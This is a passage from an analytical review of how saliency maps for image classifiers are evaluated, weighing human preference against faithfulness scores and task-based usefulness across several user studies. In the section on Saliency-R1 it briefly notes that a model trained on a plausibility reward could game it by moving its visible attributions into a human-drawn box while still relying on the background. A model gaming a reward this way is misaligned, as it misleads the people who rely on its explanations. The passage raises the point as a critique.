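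This is the best evidence that a preference can point towards the more faithful map. But the researchers had to test faithfulness separately to learn that it did so for detectors and not for classifiers. Even for detectors, the link was weak from one image to the next. The correlation between a map's plausibility and its insertion score was 0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other, and plausibility did not correlate significantly with the deletion score. Picking the more plausible of two maps for a particular street scene would therefore be only slightly better than picking at random.

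### What newer methods optimise

Several recent projects use human judgments, or stand-ins for them, to score or train explanations, but they adjust and reward different things.

| Project | What it adjusts | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| HAG-XAI | The attribution method | Similarity to where people looked |
| RISE with the PASTA-score | The attribution method | A predicted human rating, mixed with the classifier's score |
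| Saliency-R1 | The model itself | Correct answers in the right format, and maps that fall inside a box drawn by a person |

Kazmierczak and colleagues applied the version of the PASTA-score that predicts how well an explanation matches the one a person would give, so they optimised for plausibility.

They used the score to steer RISE, which gives each random pattern of hidden parts, or mask, a weight based on the classifier's score. The new weight is

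$$w=\lambda S_{\text{PASTA}}+(1-\lambda)S_{\text{classifier}}$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary RISE, and with $\lambda=1$ only the PASTA-score counts. Mixing the two made the maps slightly more precise. The maps with invented regions came from $\lambda=1$, and Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that this setting neglects the model's true behaviour.

In another application, they computed maps for each image with many methods and kept the one with the highest PASTA-score. The correlation between a map's values and the effect of changing the marked pixels averaged 0.063 for the chosen maps and 0.058 for all the methods together. They conclude that explanations can be made more pleasing without becoming less faithful. The figures support this, but both correlations are close to zero on a scale that goes up to 1, and the chosen maps are compared with the average method, not the most faithful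 one.

*Saliency-R1* changes the model instead of the explanation. Its training reward depends partly on what share of the saliency map lies inside a box a person drew around the relevant region. The paper calls this share a measure of faithfulness, but it compares the map with a human judgment, not with the model's behaviour.

This is worth trying because, if training makes the model rely on the region in the box, the plausible map becomes the accurate one. But the map shows only the direct contribution of each image region to the answer, and the researchers concede that other methods may be more faithful. A model could earn the reward by moving its direct contributions into the box while the background still influenced the answer through intermediate steps. The paper reports good deletion and insertion results for its maps, but these come from an off-the-shelf model, so they can't show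 how faithful the maps remain once training has rewarded the model for their appearance.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* objects in principle to plausibility as a goal. People explain things for purposes such as teaching, assigning blame and persuading, and plausibility is mainly a goal for someone who wants to persuade. The paper therefore treats the pursuit of plausible AI explanations as an ethical issue.

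An alternative is to optimise maps for faithfulness instead of user preference. *DeepFaith* (2025) proves that a map whose values match the effects of changing the corresponding parts of the input would be optimal on ten common automatic scores. However, the proof assumes a fixed way of changing the input, and a different way could lead to a different optimal map.

### How reliable the automatic scores are

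Defenders of preference studies can reply that the automatic scores are no better. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with the material used to replace deleted pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* made a similar comparison on breast scans, with four ways of removing the marked patches. Three overwrite a patch with a fixed value, and the fourth, attention masking, excludes it from the network's calculations. The table shows average deletion scores, where lower is better.

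| Method | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random map | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

When the test used black patches, even the best methods hardly beat a random map, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The researchers suspect that the patches, which were darker than anything in the scans, disturbed the network regardless of what they covered. When the test used attention masking instead, every method was clearly better than random.

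In the paper's averages, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout came first and second under all four procedures for removing patches, and HiResCAM came last among the real methods each time. The order changed only between methods with very similar scores, so the rankings depended less on the procedure than the paper concludes. On this evidence, an automatic score can separate good methods from poor ones but can't rank methods that are close in quality, which is also true of a small panel of people. The study used one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

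Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrow a check from psychological testing. They treat each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods by a given score, and then measure how well the judges agree:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An $\alpha$ of 1 means the score ranks the methods the same way on every image, and an $\alpha$ near 0 means the rankings are random. A score with a low $\alpha$ is little help in choosing a method for the next image.

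Some scores check whether a map describes the model accurately without deleting pixels. One test uses a mosaic of four photographs, two from one category and two from others, and a saliency map computed for the first category. The simplest score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the two matching photographs. It assumes that the classifier finds its evidence for a category in pictures of that category. A map that coloured in the two matching photographs without using the classifier would get a perfect score, so this test has the same weakness as a vote on outlines.

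Fresz and her co-authors note that a reliable test may not be valid, that is, it may not measure what it is supposed to measure. For example, people who always choose the neatest outline are reliable, but their choices may not show which map is faithful to the model. The flaws of automatic scores are a reason to use several of them, or to test methods on models with a known flaw, such as the husky classifier, but not a reason to treat preference as a measure of faithfulness.

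### Maps that nobody can read

The other reply is that faithfulness isn't enough. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people must be able to understand an explanation for it to be useful, and that understandability is independent of faithfulness. Plain gradient maps, for example, pass the scrambling test but often look like scattered dots. A map like this may be accurate about every pixel and still leave the viewer unable to tell what the classifier used.

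This is a good argument for asking people about maps, but not necessarily for asking which one they prefer. Someone may reject a map because they can't make it out or because they can see that it marks the snow. To test readability alone, a researcher can ask participants which part of the picture a map marks and check their answers against the map's values. Both the map of the snow and the outline would pass this test.

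A preference is most useful for choosing between maps that score equally well on faithfulness tests. In the study of breast scans, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336 with attention masking, but they produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion. If radiologists found one of the two easier to read, a hospital could adopt it without losing any faithfulness that the test can detect.

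## Whether the preferred map helps people

A radiologist who finds one saliency map easier to read than another may still make the same diagnoses with both. To find out whether a map is useful, researchers need to give people a task with a right answer and compare how well they do with and without the map.

### Tasks with a right answer

Three kinds of task are common.

| Task | What the participant does | What decides whether the answer is right |
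|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Guesses what the model did or saw | The model's actual output |
| Spotting errors | Says whether the model's label is correct | The true label |
| Detecting a planted bias | Works out what the model relies on | The cue that the researchers built in |

A participant who says that a classifier relied on snow is either right or wrong, but a preference between maps has no correct answer. If 60% of a panel choose map A, the other 40% haven't made a mistake.

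These tasks can still give misleading results. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who assumes it is always right will correctly predict 90% of its outputs without looking at any map. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), therefore used equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions where people could recognise the category themselves. They also point out that a method could draw a different symbol for each predicted category, which would let people read off every prediction without learning anything about how the model works. Their participants studied the maps during training and then predicted the model's output for new photographs without maps.

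In error-spotting tasks, researchers should report the results for correct and wrong predictions separately. Suppose a map makes people more suspicious, so that they catch 70% of errors instead of 50% but accept only 80% of correct predictions instead of 90%. If half the predictions are wrong, the map raises people's overall accuracy from 70% to 75%. If only one in ten is wrong, the same map lowers it from 86% to 79%.

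### The MorphoSHAP study

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured preference and performance in the same 43 people. Each participant looked at 20 photographs. For each photograph, they first saw one heatmap next to a masked copy that showed only the most important region, and answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four categories or "Not sure". They then saw the whole photograph with its correct label and the heatmaps from all four methods, and selected the best one or two.

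| Method | Objects identified correctly | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not given |

People chose MorphoSHAP four times as often as Grad-CAM, but they identified no more objects with it. They scored two percentage points higher with Grad-CAM, a difference too small to show that it is the better method. With about 244 trials per method, the 95% interval for the difference runs from three points in MorphoSHAP's favour to seven in Grad-CAM's, and it would be wider if it accounted for the similarity between answers from the same person.

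The paper says that MorphoSHAP "significantly improves" people's ability to identify the object. The supporting test found that the four methods were not all equal (F = 4.4, p < 0.01), which doesn't mean that MorphoSHAP beat each of the others. Its only clear advantage was over PartitionSHAP, an older Shapley-value method that divides the photograph into rectangles. The published F value is also what one gets by treating 976 trials as independent, although they came from only 43 people. (The counts don't quite agree, since 43 people with 20 photographs each would give 860 trials.)

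The researchers call the task forward simulation, but the right answer was the object in the photograph, not the model's prediction. A method can therefore do well by revealing a recognisable part of the object, whether or not the model used that part. If the model had labelled a husky "wolf" because of the snow, an accurate map would have uncovered the snow, which wouldn't have helped the participant recognise the dog. The study also didn't compare the maps with a random region of the same size, so it can't show how much any of them helped.

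The size of the visible region may have favoured MorphoSHAP. The researchers uncovered MorphoSHAP's most important shape, and for each other method they uncovered the most strongly marked pixels until the area was the same. This prevents a method from scoring higher by revealing more of the photograph, but it shows a complete shape for MorphoSHAP and cuts off the other maps at a size that may not suit them. Grad-CAM still did at least as well as MorphoSHAP. All four methods also scored high, which leaves little room for a better map to stand out.

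Some people may have rejected Grad-CAM's soft blobs because they were following the preference question's warning against overly broad maps.

The researchers found no significant difference in decision time between the methods (F = 0.4). The paper still says that MorphoSHAP imposed the lowest cognitive load, because its median decision time of 6.78 seconds was the shortest.

The three published preference shares add to 99.9%, which leaves almost nothing for PartitionSHAP, even though its map was among the options every time. The researchers tested whether people chose the methods equally often and reported a statistic of 552.4. If PartitionSHAP had received 0.1% of the selections, that statistic would imply only about 710 selections, fewer than the number of trials. The statistic does fit about 1,650 selections among three methods, which would mean that the researchers left PartitionSHAP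 out or counted it together with ShapBPT. It also fits if the percentages are shares of trials, in which people could pick two maps, and PartitionSHAP received a further 6% to 10%. MorphoSHAP is the clear favourite either way, but the size of its share depends on which calculation the researchers used.

MorphoSHAP also had better automatic scores than Grad-CAM. On ImageNet photographs, its deletion score was 0.126 and Grad-CAM's was 0.253 (lower is better), while its insertion score was 0.876 and Grad-CAM's was 0.685 (higher is better). People's preference for MorphoSHAP therefore agreed with the automatic scores, but MorphoSHAP had no advantage over Grad-CAM in the identification task. The researchers could use their existing data to check, for each photograph, whether people preferred the methods whose visible regions had been easiest to identify.

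### Satisfaction, ability and automatic scores

Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of measure. Their 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 categories, such as a type of animal, participants looked at three photographs with maps and estimated what percentage of the category's photographs the classifier would label correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly. Finally, they answered questionnaires about satisfaction and trust.

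| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic scores on which it was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

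The methods did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust, but Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than both other methods and significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Anyone choosing a method by questionnaire would have had no reason to pick Grad-CAM, and automatic scores would probably have led them to Guided Backpropagation. The researchers had predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best on both the questionnaires and the tasks.

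Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and the way the researchers displayed the maps may explain part of it. They laid Grad-CAM's colours over a clearly visible photograph, showed LIME's patches over a faint one and gave Guided Backpropagation no background. All participants could see the original photograph above the map, but those with Grad-CAM didn't have to match the two pictures in their heads. The study had no group without maps, so even Grad-CAM may not have helped. Participants were wrong about nearly 40% of the single photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

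Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for categories whose maps had better automatic scores. They found this for two of the three methods with the deletion score, and also for two methods with the share of the map that fell inside a box around the object. For several other scores, better scores went with worse estimates. However, all participants saw the same 12 categories, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between categories, so the associations may reflect which categories the researchers happened to draw.

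Each person in this study rated only one method and did not see the others, so the questionnaires may have missed a preference that a direct comparison would reveal. Kares and colleagues cite an earlier study by Khadivpour and colleagues in which 20 people ranked the methods and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME, but predicted the classifier's output about equally well with both. With so few people, that study could easily have missed a real difference in performance. Still, neither study found both a preference and a measurable benefit, since this one found a benefit but no difference in satisfaction.

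### Finding out what a model relies on

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, a method for testing how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a network. They also ran an experiment on saliency maps with 50 people, using photographs with captions written on them. The researchers knew whether the network relied more on the picture or the caption. People who judged this from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

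The larger experiments by Colin and colleagues had more encouraging results. Across three tasks, they recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In the first task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the image background. In the second, a classifier separated leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

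In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new ones. About 30 people trained with each of six attribution methods, another group trained without maps, and a control group trained with maps of the most eye-catching parts of each photograph. The control maps didn't depend on the model, so any benefit from them would have come from something other than information about the model, such as greater effort.

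The researchers define a method's utility as people's accuracy after training with its maps, divided by their accuracy after training without maps:

$$\text{Utility}=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})}$$

The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds for four of the eight groups, with the utility in brackets. A utility above 1 means that the maps helped.

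| Training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Eye-catching regions | 59% (0.95) | 77% (1.02) | 56% (0.94) |
| Grad-CAM | 82% (1.34) | 83% (1.10) | 54% (0.90) |
| Plain gradient | 66% (1.06) | 85% (1.13) | 60% (1.00) |

On the husky task, Grad-CAM was the most useful method and the plain gradient made no significant difference. On the leaf task, the plain gradient helped significantly and Grad-CAM did not, although the two were too close to rank. On the fox task, no method helped. A method's usefulness therefore depends on what people need to find out, which a single ranking by preference can't show.

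Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps didn't help people with the foxes because they show only locations. Knowing that a classifier used the ears doesn't help if both foxes have similar ears and the viewer can't tell which detail mattered. Consistent with this, the methods were less useful when the regions they marked looked similar in the two categories. Faithfulness, as measured by deletion, did not predict which methods would help.

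Colin and colleagues didn't ask people which maps they liked, so we don't know whether these participants would have voted against the maps that highlighted the background, which helped them in the husky task.

### Catching the model's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), asked 320 laypeople to judge whether a classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw a saliency map or three similar photographs from the training data. Half judged labels on ImageNet photographs, which show many kinds of animals and objects, and the other half judged breed labels on photographs of dogs. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

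| Additional help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the category's score when everything else is hidden. The map of the most noticeable object came from a separate program that did not use the classifier's decision. People did about as well with this map as with Grad-CAM, so they gained no detectable advantage from a map that depended on the classifier.

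Similar photographs helped people judge the classifier's label on ImageNet, where people could see that the bird lacked the colours of the species the classifier had named. The participants of Jeyakumar and colleagues also liked examples best, so here the preferred explanation was also useful. With dog breeds, however, the similar photographs made people significantly worse at judging the label, perhaps because untrained viewers can't tell very similar breeds apart. Extremal Perturbation maps also made people significantly worse at judging dog breed labels.

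These percentages come from a test in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong, partly because the researchers had altered some photographs to fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the altered photographs and reweighted the rest to match the classifier's normal mix of easy and hard cases. The ImageNet result then looked better for the maps, with the best map group right 88.8% of the time and people with only the confidence score right 84.8% of the time. For dogs, people with maps did worse than a rule that accepted every label with a confidence score of at least 50%.

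The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. Five used Grad-CAM and averaged 68.0%, while six used similar photographs and averaged 76.7%. This agrees with the laypeople's result, but there were too few experts to establish how large the difference is.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues published a set of tests called HIVE in 2022. In one test, people saw a photograph with four possible categories and a saliency map for each. The researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "class 1", so people had to choose by the maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review, reports that they did better than the 25% expected from guessing in some conditions but not in others. In another test, people often accepted wrong predictions after seeing the maps. The review suggests that the maps looked nearly the same whether the classifier was right or wrong.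 People may find such a map convincing and still have no way to spot the mistake.

### Satisfied people who did worse

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found that people who were more satisfied with the explanations did worse at judging whether answers were correct. The study used text instead of photographs. Its 136 participants read short passages, each with a question and an answer supposedly from an AI, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Some saw words highlighted by an attribution method, some saw words highlighted by other people, and others saw a written explanation or none at all.

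Among the 106 people who had explanations, performance correlated negatively with satisfaction (−0.25), the perceived helpfulness of the explanations (−0.26) and trust in the AI (−0.38). People accepted 95% of the correct answers but also 48% of the wrong ones, so most of the points they lost came from accepting wrong answers.

The comparison between types of highlighting points the same way, although the differences in performance were not significant.

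| Highlighted words | Rating for helpfulness | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | Highest | 72% |
| Chosen by Integrated Gradients | Lowest | 81% |
| None | – | 79% |

Pafla and colleagues speculate that the less helpful highlights made people read the passage more carefully. They also suggest that people judge a map by whether it marks the words they would have marked themselves. If so, a well-placed highlight can reassure someone who has already accepted a wrong answer.

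The negative correlations may depend on the AI being wrong half the time. A participant who trusted every answer would score 50% in this study, but 95% with an AI that was right 95% of the time. With such an AI, trust and performance might well be positively correlated. The correlations also don't show that satisfaction causes mistakes. Careless reading may lead people both to miss the AI's errors and to finish the study satisfied. The result does show that high satisfaction can't be taken as evidence of good performance.

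### When saliency maps help at all

The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* collected 68 studies of saliency maps and task performance published up to early 2024. Of these, 47 compared people who had maps with people who had no explanation. Maps improved performance in 55% of the 47, had no effect in 70% and harmed it in 30%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another.

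Whether maps helped depended mostly on the task.

| What people had to do | Did the maps help? |
|---|---|
| Find out that a model relies on a bias | Usually |
| Learn which features distinguish unfamiliar categories | Yes, in the few studies that tested it |
| Understand why a model confuses similar categories | No |
| Classify everyday photographs | No convincing evidence |
| Classify specialist images, such as medical scans | Usually not |

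The review's explanation is that a saliency map can only show people where to look. This helps a developer who suspects that a classifier uses the background, or a student who doesn't know which part of a leaf matters. It adds little when people already know where the object is, or when they can see the right region but can't interpret it.

When the maps helped also tended to depend on what people were judging. They helped people judge the AI mostly when its prediction was wrong, because they could reveal a strange reason for it, but helped people judge the image only when the prediction was right. In one medical study, they helped doctors recognise a disease that was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

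The review counts how many studies found an effect without measuring how large it was, and it included studies regardless of size or quality. Only about half of them reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. The review's percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often maps help, but the differences between tasks are easier to trust because they have a plausible explanation.

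The reviewed studies give mixed evidence on whether better-liked maps are more useful. In a study of a model that answers questions about pictures, maps that people rated highly improved their performance, and maps with low ratings made it worse. This is the best evidence in the review that people's judgments of a map can predict its usefulness. But in another study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and deliberately distorted maps. In a third, well-placed maps that were easy to interpret led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

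### What preference data are good for

Defenders of preference studies can argue that people ignore tools they dislike. Participants in an experiment look at a map because the researcher shows it to them, but a doctor at work can close it. If doctors never open the more useful of two maps, it won't help them, and the hospital might have foreseen this from a preference study. This argument supports measuring whether people would use a map, but a single choice on a survey is only weak evidence of daily use. A trial that counts how often doctors open each map would provide better evidence.

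Another argument is that asking people is an easy way to find unreadable displays. Nguyen and colleagues ran a small pilot study and dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because the maps were too noisy to be useful. They therefore didn't have to recruit about 30 people for each of these methods in each half of the main study.

Such screening can also discard useful maps. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were two of the three methods that significantly helped people on the leaf images. A method whose map looks like noise on a photograph of a bird may show the veins of a leaf very well. Before dropping a method, researchers should try it on the kind of image and task they want to use it for, and perhaps draw the same values in a clearer style.

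Preference data can support the claim that a panel would rather look at one map than another, or that a display needs work before anyone tests it further. They can also settle the choice between maps that have proved equally useful. If the MorphoSHAP study had tested people on a task that required understanding the model, and they had performed nearly the same with MorphoSHAP and Grad-CAM, the 60% share would have been a good reason to choose MorphoSHAP. The preference alone doesn't support the paper's broader claim that the method "aligns significantly better with human interpretability", if this means people understand the model better.

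Preference studies are cheaper than tests of usefulness, but the difference can be small when the participants are laypeople. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one method on one task costs about $50. Specialists' time is much more expensive, so a hospital may get only an hour from five radiologists. The radiologists could spend most of that hour diagnosing scans with known results, some with each map and some with none, and then say which map they would like to keep.
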